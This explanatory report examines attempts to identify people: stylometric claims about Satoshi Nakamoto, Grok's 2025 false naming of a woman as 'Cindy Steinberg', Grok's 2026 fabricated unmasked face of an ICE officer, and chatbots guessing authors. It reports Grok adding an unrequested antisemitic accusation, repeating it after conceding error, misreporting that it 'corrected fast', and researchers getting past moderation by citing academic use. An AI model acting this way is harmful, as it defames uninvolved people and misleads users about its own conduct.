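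The filters are also more likely to pick out people who wrote a lot. Suppose a writer confuses "its" and "it's" in 1 post out of 100. With 10 posts, the writer has about a 10% chance of showing the habit, but with 1,000 posts it is almost certain to appear. Volume matters even more for a habit such as switching between two spellings, which can only show up if the writer uses the word at least twice. Unchained reported that Back made a similar point in his defence, saying he had posted so much about electronic cash that any search was likely to turn him up.

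### The 67 shared errors

The hyphenation test was better designed. Carreyrou and Freedman used an AI model to check Satoshi's writing against the hyphens section of the Times's stylebook. The model found 325 distinct errors. Back had made 67 of them, or 21%, and the next closest person 38.

The list of errors came from Satoshi's text, so nobody could have tailored the individual items to Back. The gap between 67 and 38 is real evidence, but it is weaker than it looks, partly because Carreyrou decided to examine hyphens after noticing that Satoshi and Back both misused them. These are also raw counts, and someone who discussed electronic cash for years had many more chances to get "file sharing" or "proof of work" wrong than someone who mentioned it twice.

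Another test counted the words without synonyms that each person's writing shared with Satoshi's, on the theory that someone disguising their style can't easily replace such words. Back shared 521, more than anyone else. A few others came close, but they had written many more posts, so the amount of writing can't explain his lead here. However, the words were mostly technical terms, and a shared subject may explain much of the overlap.

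### Why insiders sound alike

People who discuss a narrow subject together learn its terms from one another. Only Back and Hal Finney, a programmer who received the first bitcoin payment, had used the phrase "partial pre-image" on the lists before Satoshi did, and Back tended to hyphenate it as Satoshi did. Back and Finney both used it when writing about Hashcash, which Satoshi built into Bitcoin. If Satoshi learned how Hashcash worked from Back's explanations, he might easily have copied the spelling along with the idea, so the match doesn't establish that he was Back.

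Carreyrou also narrows the candidates to one by a second method. Eight people on the lists had written "proof-of-work" with hyphens as a noun, four had mentioned an obscure Russian currency called WebMoney, and only Back had done both. Finding one such person would be surprising if the two habits were unrelated, since the expected overlap in a pool of 620 would be about 0.05 people. But both habits are much more common among people who write constantly about digital payments, and Carreyrou looked for the second clue because he wanted to narrow down the group of eight.

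Borrowing doesn't explain every similarity between Back's writing and Satoshi's. Nobody picks up the habit of ending sentences with "also" from a technical paper, and Satoshi's phrase for destroying coins, "burning the money", had only one precedent on the mailing lists, in a message Back sent in 1999. These similarities are some evidence, but they are also the kind an investigator finds after months of looking for overlaps in two people's work.

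### The expert's result

Carreyrou also commissioned a more conventional analysis from Florian Cafiero, a computational linguist who had helped the Times identify two people behind the QAnon conspiracy movement. Cafiero had already tried and failed to identify Satoshi for a book. His method compares how often writers use common words such as "the" and "of", which depend less on the subject. He compared the Bitcoin paper with academic papers by 12 suspects, including Back. This time he left out the papers Back had written with colleagues and used only Back's doctoral thesis and the Hashcash paper.

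Back came closest, but Finney was so near that Cafiero could barely distinguish the two, and he called the result inconclusive. When Cafiero then changed how the program measured the distance between texts, other suspects moved ahead of Back, and Cafiero called that result inconclusive too.

Carreyrou deserves credit for reporting both results. He suggests that Satoshi may have disguised his style, and he found that Back was thinking in 1998 about how to defeat such analysis. Disguise is possible, but invoking it makes the test one-sided. A clear match would have supported the theory, yet Carreyrou took the lack of one as a sign of Satoshi's cunning, and then of Back's. If Satoshi was careful enough to alter his use of "the" and "of", he might also have faked a few British spellings and misplaced hyphens.

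Other analyses favour the computer scientist Nick Szabo. Bitcoin Institute's *Five top contenders in a pool of 12,739* (2026) cites two earlier studies, and its own reanalysis of a third, that put him closest among the named candidates. It also says the differences are too small to identify the inventor.

### Back's denial and his critics

Carreyrou put his evidence to Back for two hours in a hotel room in El Salvador in January 2026. Back denied being Satoshi more than half a dozen times. Carreyrou noted when Back's face reddened, and thought one denial revealing because it included the words "that's my position". When Carreyrou quoted Satoshi's remark about being better with code than with words, Back replied that he had done a lot of talking "for somebody". Carreyrou took this as a slip, as though Back were treating the remark as his own. Back said he had been responding to a general observation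 about technical people. His reply is ambiguous, and someone two hours into an interrogation about his own writing could easily lose track of whose words he was discussing.

After publication, Back wrote on X that his long interest in electronic cash explained why people kept finding connections. He called the rest coincidence and "similar phrases from people with similar experience and interests", according to Quartz (2026).

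Reactions among people who know the field were mixed. Fortune called Back "not a bad guess". Schneier, a cryptographer who had belonged to the Cypherpunks list, found the article convincing but added that "it's written to be convincing". He has no view on who Satoshi is. Gutmann (2026), in *MAybe he's Adam Back, maybe not*, passed on a method for producing such stories, with Mick Jagger as the example: choose your Satoshi, collect whatever fits, ignore the rest, and announce the result.

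The most substantial objection concerns Bitcoin's code, which the Times did not analyse. Who Wrote Bitcoin compared 12 features of the first release with Back's known code and found that only one matched. Bitcoin looks like the work of someone used to writing Windows programs in C++, while Back's public code from before Bitcoin was written in C for Unix systems. This isn't decisive either, because Back's doctoral project involved C++, programmers can change their habits, and nobody has properly compared Bitcoin's code with the C++ he has worked on since 2013. The same site surveyed more than 30 people from the Cypherpunks list and found that none of them coded like Satoshi, which is evidence against the assumption that Satoshi was one of them.

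In spring 2026 a documentary called *Finding Satoshi* proposed that Finney and Sassaman had created Bitcoin together. Protos' *Are we done Finding Satoshi?* reports that the film ruled Back out because his posting times didn't match Satoshi's. Carreyrou had ruled out both Finney and Sassaman, mainly because they were dead by August 2015, when an email arrived from one of Satoshi's accounts. He also uses that email as evidence for Back, since it matched Back's position in a dispute about Bitcoin's future and its language resembled his. A hacker had taken over another of Satoshi's accounts the year before, though nobody has shown that the email is a forgery. If it is fake, Carreyrou loses some of his evidence for Back and his main reason for excluding Finney and Sassaman.

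### How sure anyone can be

Carreyrou told NPR in April that he was 99 to 100% certain, according to Head Topics' *Journalist Claims Satoshi Nakamoto Quietly Addresses Quantum Threats to Bitcoin*. That article, from around the start of December 2026, mistakenly says that he had named Finney, who died in 2014, and that Finney has repeatedly denied it.

The analyst Eric Ringger fed the Times's evidence into a statistical model and got a probability above 99.99%. *Who Wrote Bitcoin* objects that he took all his evidence from a single investigation, counted Cafiero's inconclusive result as support, and treated clues from the same archive as independent.

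A rough calculation shows how strong the evidence would have to be to make it 99% likely that Back is Satoshi. If there is an even chance that Satoshi was one of the 620, and each of them is equally likely before the evidence is considered, Back starts with a 1 in 1,240 chance. Evidence that is 1,000 times as likely to appear if he is Satoshi as if he isn't would raise that to about 45%. He would be by far the best candidate, but still slightly more likely than not to be the wrong man. To reach 99%, the evidence would have to be about 120,000 times as likely.

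### A signature from Satoshi

A digital signature would be much better evidence than any of this. The private key that controls an early bitcoin has a matching public key. Whoever holds the private key can use it to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Without the private key, producing a valid signature is practically impossible, and one copied from an old message won't fit a new one. A candidate could pass a convincing test by signing a sentence that a sceptic chose that day, using a key from one of Bitcoin's first blocks. Moving coins from such a block would also work, because a transfer requires a signature.

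Anyone can check a public cryptographic signature without relying on a journalist. Meyer (2016) reported in *Bitcoin’s ‘Creator’ Has Finally Unmasked Himself. (Maybe.)* that in 2016 the Australian entrepreneur Craig Wright took what he called proof that he was Satoshi to the BBC, the Economist and GQ. In 2024 the High Court in London ruled that he wasn't Satoshi and had forged documents on a large scale.

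Even a valid signature shows only who controls a key now, and that could be an heir, a business partner or a thief. The key must also be Satoshi's. The usual estimate that he owns about 1.1 million bitcoins comes from a pattern in the early blocks, which suggests one person produced them but doesn't prove who.

Hackers broke into Arkham, a company that tracks who owns bitcoin addresses, and wrongly marked some addresses as Satoshi's, according to IT之家's *Arkham 回应“中本聪钱包异动* (2026). When 50 bitcoins moved from one of these addresses on December 5, 2026, investors feared that Satoshi had begun to sell. The coins belonged to another early user, as Минфин's *Хакеры подделали данные о кошельке Сатоши Накамото* (2026) explains.

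This test may also soon become unreliable. In March 2026 Google researchers cut their estimate of the size of quantum computer needed to break Bitcoin's signatures to fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of earlier figures. Many of Satoshi's public keys are visible, so a powerful enough machine could work out the private ones. 虎嗅网's *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026) points out that a signature would then prove nothing, even if the real Satoshi made it.

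A signature made with Satoshi's private key could also clear Back and Todd, but only if someone else provided it, because neither man can prove that he lacks the key. If Back is not Satoshi, his best hope of ending the matter is that the real Satoshi, silent since at least 2015, decides to speak, or that Back finds an alibi as specific as Todd's photographs.

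## Grok and the "Cindy Steinberg" account (2025)

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the AI chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrongly named a woman in a screenshot as Cindy Steinberg and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. Grok answers questions in public posts on the social network X. An X account using the name Cindy Steinberg had posted abuse about the children, but there is no evidence that the woman was connected to the account. A real Cindy Steinberg, who campaigns for people in chronic pain, then had to state publicly that she had not made the remarks.

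### One name, several people

The floods killed more than 100 people in early July, including children from a Christian summer camp. The account's operator called white children "future fascists" and wished for more floods, according to posts quoted in The Blaze's *'Adolf Hitler, no question'*. The account soon disappeared, and the posts survive mainly as screenshots.

Nobody has publicly established who ran the "Cindy Steinberg" account. Musk Watch called it "possibly a troll account", and The Daily Dot (2025) described it as likely fake. The New York Times opinion column *Musk's chatbot started spouting Nazi propaganda. That's not the worst part* (2025) treats it as settled that the account was a fake meant to provoke outrage. Fox Business' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, goes on antisemitic tirade* blames antisemites posing as a Jewish woman. That would explain the name and the posts very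 well, but it is a claim about the motives of people nobody has identified.

The woman in the screenshot was wearing military fatigues in a TikTok video about women in the armed forces. The account may also have used pictures of another person. Black America Web says they showed a model, but its report is weak evidence. If a stranger did copy a model's pictures, the model is not responsible for what the stranger wrote. The advocate shares only a name with the account.

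### "Who is this lady?"

That morning an X user posted the screenshot, which showed the woman responding to a demeaning comment about female soldiers. Another user asked Grok, "Who is this lady?" According to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update*, Grok replied that she was Cindy Steinberg, a "radical leftist", and gave the account's handle. It said she was "gleefully celebrating" the deaths of white children and added, "that surname? Every damn time, as they say." "Every damn time" comes from an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames.

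The user had asked only who she was, and Grok added the accusation. WIRED's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) and The Forward's *Calling itself 'MechaHitler,' Elon Musk's AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies* both point out that the picture had no apparent connection to the floods. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), NPR reported that the account appeared unrelated to the woman, after finding what seems to be the same video on TikTok from 2021. NBC News also reported that Grok had the wrong person. Israel National News reported that a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, led to an old TikTok video in which she wore a name tag with a different surname.

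The video was made four years before the 2025 floods, so she wasn't talking about them, but its date doesn't establish who ran the account. The tag shows that Grok gave her the wrong surname, though that wouldn't by itself rule her out if the operator had invented the name Steinberg. But she doesn't have to be ruled out, because nobody has produced a reason to suspect her.

The New York Times column describes Grok as trying to work out who was behind the account. In the exchange Mediaite reproduced, however, the user asked about a face. Grok's answer confused these two questions, and a reader could easily think that Grok had unmasked the account's operator.

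### From a face to a motive

It isn't clear how Grok connected the woman's face with the account. Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), summarising Rolling Stone, says the chatbot had apparently absorbed heavy antisemitic abuse that users were directing at the account. If so, Grok may have picked up a name that many people on X were angry about that day, without comparing any faces. In the Sunil Tripathi case, by contrast, a schoolmate who had met him thought a bombing suspect looked like him.

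Even a real resemblance to the account's pictures would have been weak evidence of who ran it. People who run fake accounts often use photographs of strangers, so a good match may identify the person photographed instead of the operator.

Grok also treated the account's display name as its operator's legal name. X users can choose any display name, and there was no apparent reason to think this one was genuine. Grok made the same mistake without a screenshot when it replied to one of the account's own posts. According to Israel National News, the reply described the author as Jewish and gave the reason as "Her name's Steinberg, so yeah". Newsweek had similarly taken "Satoshi Nakamoto" for a birth name, but it had looked for a man with that name and checked some of his history.

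Journalists made a milder version of the mistake. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s New and Improved AI Tool Is Spouting Antisemitic Hate* reported that screenshots appeared to show "her" calling the flood victims future fascists. Mediaite wrote that Grok had "identified the woman" and then attacked "her last name". This wording is less clumsy than repeating "the account using the name Cindy Steinberg", but it encourages readers to believe in a person who may not exist.

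Grok then used the surname as evidence of motive. It claimed that radicals who celebrate such deaths often have Ashkenazi Jewish surnames, and called this "empirical observation". But people who repeat the meme notice the surnames that fit and ignore the rest, and Grok gave no count of either. The Daily Beast quoted another reply in which Grok called the pattern "anecdotal but persistent".

In a case like this, the surname may even be a reason to suspect a hoax, because somebody who wants to smear a group has an obvious motive to choose a name associated with it. To use invented numbers, suppose 1 in 10 accounts that post such abuse is a hoax meant to make Jews look hateful, and half of the hoaxes use a recognisably Jewish surname, compared with 1 in 50 of the other accounts. Out of 1,000 accounts, 50 hoaxes and 18 others would have such a surname, so seeing one would raise the chance of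 a hoax from 10% to about 74%.

### Conceding the error and repeating it

Several users told Grok that it had the wrong person. CBS News reports that Grok acknowledged the apparent error several times but kept referring to the "seemingly fictional" Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* notes that many users thought Grok seemed fixated on the name.

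Grok probably kept naming the wrong woman partly because a chatbot writes each reply from the text it is given, which can include earlier posts in the thread and material it retrieves. An apology in one thread doesn't automatically affect its answers in another. Within a single thread, the original accusation may still be there alongside the correction, and a new question can easily prompt the chatbot to repeat it. xAI has not published an analysis of these replies.

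Grok's concessions were also weak evidence that it had checked anything. Musk said the next day that it had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". A chatbot like that might withdraw a correct answer as readily as a wrong one if a user objected. The concession was right in this case, but the evidence for that comes from the reporters who traced the video.

Grok later wrote that "Cindy Steinberg" had turned out to be a "groyper troll hoax" and claimed, "I corrected fast," according to The Blaze. Groypers are a loose movement of far-right internet activists. The repeated references that CBS News describes are hard to reconcile with a fast correction. Grok had also replaced one confident claim about the operator with another, again without showing who ran the account. The quoted correction was about the account and did not tell readers that the woman in the screenshot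 was uninvolved.

Grok's accounts of its own behaviour deserve little trust. One reply attributed its remarks about surnames to Musk's "recent tweaks", but WIRED cautions that language models can't diagnose themselves. The next day, Grok denied making the posts praising Hitler (CNBC, *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot denies that it praised Hitler*, 2025). When a reporter for The Forward asked the private version of Grok about the antisemitic claims, it repeatedly replied that it could not analyse the post because some content was deleted or protected.

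Deleting the first reply was worth doing because it stopped new readers from finding it on X, but the deletions also made the record harder to correct. Screenshots of the accusation had already spread, and people who saw them could no longer open the original thread to read the objections underneath.

### What xAI blamed and what it changed

Over the weekend before the incident, xAI had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its replies. In one new line, which it removed on July 8, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". Grok's reply about the woman failed that condition because nothing substantiated it. The condition is of little use if the model can't distinguish its well-supported claims from its unsupported ones.

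At about 7 p.m. Eastern time that day, xAI announced that it was removing inappropriate posts and had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). It also temporarily stopped Grok from replying.

Late on Friday, July 11, the company apologised and gave a fuller explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. It said that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought back old instructions by mistake. xAI singled out three of them after running experiments to see which were responsible:

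- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply like a human, keep the exchange engaging and avoid repeating information already in the post.

xAI said that these lines had made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. This is a plausible account of the tone and some of the repetition. It doesn't cover everything, because WIRED found that Grok had already blamed "Jewish executives" for subversive themes in Hollywood films on Sunday, July 6, the day before the update.

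The explanation also doesn't cover how Grok attached a name to the woman's face. The third instruction may have contributed, because a name and a scandal are more engaging than "I don't know who this is" and add something new to the post. This is speculation, and Grok might have guessed a name even without the old instructions.

The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time on July 8. By xAI's account, staff had noticed the bad responses that morning, so the faulty version stayed online for at least three more hours while they investigated. Given what Grok was posting, the company could reasonably have switched off its replies before looking for the cause.

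xAI said it had removed the old code and redesigned the whole system to prevent further abuse, and it published the new system prompt. Those steps were aimed at extremist content. A filter for hate speech might catch the remark about the surname, but it could let through a polite sentence that gives a stranger the wrong name and says she welcomed the deaths of children. None of the changes xAI announced dealt specifically with naming people in pictures, and in 2026 Grok generated an invented face for an immigration agent.

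Politicians also concentrated on the antisemitism. On July 21, a bipartisan group of senators and representatives wrote to Musk to ask about Grok's training data and how xAI tested its updates. Their letter, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), contains no question about wrongly identifying people.

### The people confused with the account

GCN, an Irish LGBTQ+ publication, reports in *X's chatbot Grok faces backlash after spreading extremist misinformation* that the advocate issued a statement distancing herself from the incident and clarifying that she had not made the comments. The article doesn't report any threats against her or how many people had confused her with the account. Still, having to publicly deny celebrating the deaths of children is itself a harm, especially for someone whose work depends on public trust.

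Grok's first reply pointed to an X account and did not mention the advocate's work. But anyone who looks up a name is likely to find the best-known person with that name, and may stop there. At least one news outlet made the connection. Hindustan Times' *What does 'MechaHitler' mean?* (2025) presented Grok's remark about the surname as a comment about the advocate and gave her job title. It didn't attribute the flood posts to her, but a reader who had seen Grok's accusation elsewhere could now connect it to her.

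Much less is known about the woman in the screenshot. News coverage of the incident doesn't include her reaction, and it isn't clear whether she learned of the accusation or whether strangers contacted her. Reporters had a good reason to look into the name tag, since it helped show that Grok was wrong, but publishing the surname on it risks making an uninvolved woman easier to find. Naming the model whose photographs the account is said to have used would carry the same risk.

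The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1146* collects 34 reports on Grok's posts and lists those harmed as X users, the Jewish community and the general public. Neither the woman in the screenshot nor the advocate is on that list. Most of the attention went to Grok's praise of Hitler, so the lack of reported harassment is poor evidence that none took place.

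## Grok's invented face and the men named Steve Grove (2026)

On January 7, 2026, a masked officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, aged 37, in her car in Minneapolis. Within hours, X users had asked Grok to remove the mask from a video still, and the face it generated spread online with the name Steve Grove. At least two men with that name received a large amount of abuse, though neither was connected to the shooting. The next day, reporters used court records to identify the officer as Jonathan Ross.

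### "Remove this person's face mask"

Bystanders filmed the shooting, but the officer kept his mask on. One X user posted a picture of a masked officer and told Grok to remove the mask, and Grok produced a realistic picture of a bare-faced man, according to AFP's *After Minneapolis shooting, social media became flooded with AI fabrications*. Other versions showed him smiling or with both hands on his phone, according to PolitiFact writer Tuquero's *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (2026).

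Not everyone who shared the pictures said that Grok had made them. Duke (2026), in *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, found one X user who credited Grok in the caption and another who presented the face as the killer's and asked whether anyone had seen him. The head of an anti-Trump political committee posted the images with the words "We need his name" and drew more than 1.3 million views. He later said he had deleted the post after learning that AI was involved, but AFP reported that it was still visible.

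The fakes were convincing partly because they kept the officer's real uniform, his pose and the street behind him. Chatbots didn't reliably expose them. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) describes showing one to Google's Gemini, which answered that it was probably a real photograph. Gemini can check for the invisible watermark that Google's tools add, but this picture came from a different tool.

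### Why nobody can recover a covered face

An image model learns from a huge number of pictures which features tend to appear together. If a user asks it to remove a mask, it fills the gap with a nose, mouth and jaw that look natural below the visible eyes, a process called inpainting. Many different lower faces would look natural there, and the model produces one of them.

The still contains almost no information about what the masked man's mouth looks like. The generated mouth depends on the visible part of the picture, the user's request, what the model has learned about faces in general, and chance. Unless the training data includes unmasked pictures of the same man, none of these reveals his actual mouth. A snug mask may hint at the shape of his jaw, but many faces would still fit. A better model would draw a more realistic mouth, but the result would still be a guess.

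NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* reported that experts advise against trying to unmask anyone with AI. It quoted one by name, Hany Farid, a specialist in digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, who warned that AI tends to "hallucinate facial details", so an enhanced picture can be clear but useless for identifying the person. In a fact-check by AP (2026), he said that in his opinion no technique could accurately reconstruct the officer's identity with half the officer's face covered.

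A blurry picture of a whole face still contains traces of the mouth and jaw that software may be able to use, whereas a mask blocks them. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports that AI enhancement raised recognition accuracy on degraded pictures by 55.4 percentage points. However, *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) cautions that a better-looking picture doesn't guarantee a better match, even when the whole face is visible.

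### How close the generated faces come

The Minneapolis case prompted Cooper and Farid's *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026). They cut the lower half off 400 photographs of faces and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to fill it in. They gave Grok only 80 of the photographs because they had to enter them by hand. Face-recognition software then scored how closely each result matched the original photograph, on a scale from −1 to 1.

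| Pictures compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two photographs of the same person | 0.71 |
| Original and Gemini's version | 0.52 |
| Original and Grok's version | 0.51 |
| Original and ChatGPT's version | 0.34 |
| Two different people of the same gender and race | 0.04 |

These scores suggest that Gizmodo was too harsh in calling such a picture roughly as useful as a random photo from the internet. The generated faces were much closer to the right person than a stranger's face would be. But each one included the real upper half of the face, which anyone with the original still image already had. The presence of that half, in its original pose and lighting, probably explains much of the similarity.

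The invented part also changes with each attempt. When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same US senator 100 times, the similarity between the generated faces and the senator's real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Anyone who had asked for a second picture of the Minneapolis officer might have noticed that it showed a somewhat different man.

To see whether the pictures could identify anyone, the researchers had ChatGPT and Gemini remove real masks from photographs of 91 senators, then compared the results with the senators' official portraits. They set the face-recognition software to wrongly match only about one in a million pairs of different people. At that setting, it failed to match 52% of the unmasked faces to the right senator, and a second program failed on 45%. Both programs almost always matched two ordinary photographs of the same person.

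Suppose someone searches for an unmasked face in a gallery of 10 million people of the right gender and race, including the person sought. At the strict setting, about 10 strangers would match, and the right person would match 48% of the time. Any one match would have about a 5% chance of being correct. A looser setting, which accepts 1 stranger in 100, would match the right person 92% of the time, but it would also match 100,000 strangers. These figures are rough because Cooper and Farid extrapolated the strict setting from a few hundred faces. An obscure officer's face might also be harder to reconstruct than a senator's, which the models may have seen many times.

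The visible part of a face can still help, especially in ruling people out. Another viral post claimed that a man with a Nazi tattoo behind his ear was the officer. AP compared the man with video of the shooting and found that the officer had no tattoo there and had a differently shaped earlobe.

### Where the name came from

Grok generated a face, but there is no evidence that it supplied the name, which it did do in the Cindy Steinberg case. NPR, AP and *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent* (Thompson, 2026) all reported that the name's origin was unclear.

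Renée DiResta, who studies disinformation, thought that users had probably run a generated face through a reverse image search, which returned the wrong name. Hillis (2026), in *False Identification of ICE Shooter as "Steve Grove" Targets Unrelated Individuals*, presents this as DiResta's conjecture. Gizmodo suggested something similar, but also that the rumour may have started with the name of the Minnesota Star Tribune's publisher. Cooper and Farid state as fact that users ran an image search and cite NPR, whose article doesn't mention one.

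The best evidence that the name came from a face search is that a Missouri gun-shop owner called Steven Grove resembles the generated face, according to Tuquero. But the name could also have come first, and people could then have looked through the Steve Groves they found online for one with a similar face. Either way, the resemblance proves very little, because he would have been picked for looking like the picture, and half of the face in it was made up.

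### The gun-shop owner and the publisher

The gun-shop owner woke on January 8 to find angry strangers posting on his Facebook page. He told a local newspaper that he never goes by "Steve", didn't work for ICE and had 20 inches of hair. He had spent the previous day at his shop or at home, and he told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota.

Hillis said that he and his family received threats and that the rumour damaged his business's reputation. Meta then removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. He still had his shop's page, which he used to tell people what had happened.

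The other target, Steve Grove, is the publisher and chief executive of the Minnesota Star Tribune. In his newsletter, he quoted a post in which someone proposed finding his address and promised, "We will be his nightmare!" Thousands more posts followed, many of them harsher. Some people called for a boycott of the newspaper.

The Star Tribune said it was monitoring a "coordinated online disinformation campaign" and that the officer had "no known affiliation" with the paper. It may have had private evidence of coordination, but thousands of people copying one another would look much the same. The paper could also have issued a firmer denial than "no known affiliation," because it knew its publisher had not been working as an immigration officer that morning. Perhaps it wanted to avoid repeating his name beside the accusation.

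### How a picture supports a name

When a post gives only a name, readers may wonder how the author knows. Adding a face seems to answer the question, because it suggests that somebody saw the man unmasked and recognised him. Thompson reproduces a Facebook post that attached one of the generated pictures and urged people to contact the county prosecutor and demand charges against "Steve Grove, the ICE agent".

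The picture was no evidence for the name. Grok would have produced an equally realistic face whatever the officer was called, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The side-by-side pictures of Sunil Tripathi were also poor evidence, but both faces in them were real.

An invented face can also make people doubt a correct identification. After the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in 2025, people used AI to sharpen the FBI's pictures of the suspect. When police arrested a man, some people were confused because his mugshot looked nothing like the altered versions.

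### Everyone with the same name

Even a correct name does not identify someone if other people share it. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 adults in the United States are called Steve or Steven Grove. If the officer had been one of them, a stranger who picked one at random would still have had a 199 in 200 chance of being wrong.

As with the name Cindy Steinberg, suspicion fell on people who were easy to look up, in this case a gun-shop owner with a public page and the publisher of a large newspaper. Coincidences also counted against them, because the gun-shop owner looked like the picture and the publisher worked in Minneapolis. They couldn't both have been the officer, but an accuser who believed the name could choose whichever coincidence seemed more convincing.

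Because the two men shared a name, proof that the gun-shop owner was in Missouri would have cleared him but given anyone who still trusted the name more reason to suspect the publisher. Clearing both men at once required evidence that the name was wrong.

Good's first name caused a similar but smaller mix-up. People circulated photographs of a former WWE wrestler and her young daughter as pictures of Good. The wrestler replied, "Wrong Renée," and sent her condolences to Good's family.

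### How reporters found the right name

Hours after the shooting, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said that a vehicle had dragged the same officer in an earlier incident. Her department confirmed the next day that she meant an arrest in Bloomington, Minnesota, in June 2025. Prosecutors had charged the driver, and his trial had left a public record.

Documents in the case, including hospital photo exhibits and the jury instructions, named the injured officer as Jonathan Ross, though the indictment didn't name him. A law enforcement source confirmed that Ross was the shooter, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Star Tribune identifies ICE agent who fatally shot woman in Minneapolis* (2026). The Intercept (2026) credits the paper with naming him first. AP and NPR also identified him, which mattered because the Star Tribune's publisher was among the accused and people were already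 alleging a cover-up by the paper.

This was a much better clue than a face because it came from officials who knew which officer had fired, and it pointed to one person instead of a type of person. The documents also predated the shooting, so nobody had written them with a suspect in mind. The separate source was useful because the method would have failed if the officials had confused two officers.

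Hillis writes that a Homeland Security spokeswoman confirmed Ross's identity, but AP and PolitiFact reported that federal officials had not named him. The spokeswoman told PolitiFact that the department would not "expose" his name, and she told the Star Tribune to delete its story. The paper said it had named Ross because he was a government employee at the centre of a high-profile investigation, and noted that Minnesota normally releases the names of state and local officers involved in shootings. The department was understandably concerned for the officer's safety, but a public statement that he wasn't called Steve Grove could have helped two other men without revealing who he was.

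### After January

The publisher kept his job. In a March podcast, transcribed in the Medill Local News Initiative's *Steve Grove on AI, Building Trust and Reinventing the Minnesota Star Tribune* (2026), he talked about rebuilding readers' trust. It isn't clear whether Meta restored the gun-shop owner's account.

On January 24, federal agents killed another person in Minneapolis, Alex Pretti, and social media users again named an uninvolved man as one of the shooters. This time they used a real photograph of him from his X profile rather than an AI-generated image. He had been at home in Ohio, posting about the snow forecast, and gave PolitiFact timestamped video as proof, as Tuquero reported in *Social media posts misidentify Alex Pretti shooter* (2026).

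When AFP asked xAI about the Minneapolis pictures, xAI sent an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies." That week Musk and X promised action against people who used Grok to make illegal content, according to Mother Jones' *Grok Deepfaked Renée Nicole Good's Body Into a Bikini* (2026). But a made-up face for a masked man isn't obviously illegal. When Cooper and Farid tested Grok after the shooting, it was still completing half-hidden faces, and so were ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers told the chatbots that the work was for academic research, because automatic moderation sometimes flagged their requests. It is unclear whether xAI has restricted unmasking since then.

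Novak's *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that xAI sued a user in July 2026, accusing them of making illegal sexual images, and that its complaint described Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control". That description doesn't fit the Minneapolis pictures very well, because although users asked for a face and some passed it off as real, Grok supplied the nose, mouth and jaw.

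Grok has also been unreliable at judging whether pictures are real. In September it repeatedly described an altered photograph of a White House dinner as authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini both rejected it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026).

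## Chatbots asked to name the author of a short text (2026)

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished draft into three chatbots and asked who had written it. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, named her. ChatGPT named Matt Yglesias and Gemini named Scott Alexander, two other popular writers. If the passage had been an anonymous post, ChatGPT and Gemini would each have attributed it to someone who had nothing to do with it.

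### Five samples

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper (2026) reports the chatbots' answers for five pieces of her own writing, several in genres she had never published in.

| Sample | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a column about a Ukrainian TV comedy | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
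| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay from 15 years earlier | Piper | Piper | not reported |

A week earlier, the previous version of Claude had firmly attributed the film review to Elizabeth Sandifer. Everyone wrongly named has published a good deal.

To keep Claude from looking up whose account it was, Piper turned off its memory, had a friend repeat the tests on his computer, and also used the API, the interface for software developers. One reader who tried to repeat her test kept getting Alexander and Yglesias, then noticed that most of Claude's guesses came from a list of writers in the reader's own settings. Without the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, describe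 a worse leak, in which Anthropic's coding tool quoted the account holder's email address while working out who had written a text.

Piper's prompts gave Claude some help. With the film review, she told it that the passage was part of a series testing how many words it needed to identify an author, which implies that the author is identifiable. Claude was reluctant to name a college applicant, so she pressed it harder. She also noted that the essay's subject, competitive debating, might have revealed who she was.

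### The reasons the models gave

Piper found that the models' justifications were often "absolute nonsense". Claude's was that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, famously love the film she had reviewed, a claim she doubts. ChatGPT's was that the application essay was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy ideas. That is hard to see in a teenager's essay about debating unless one already has Piper in mind.

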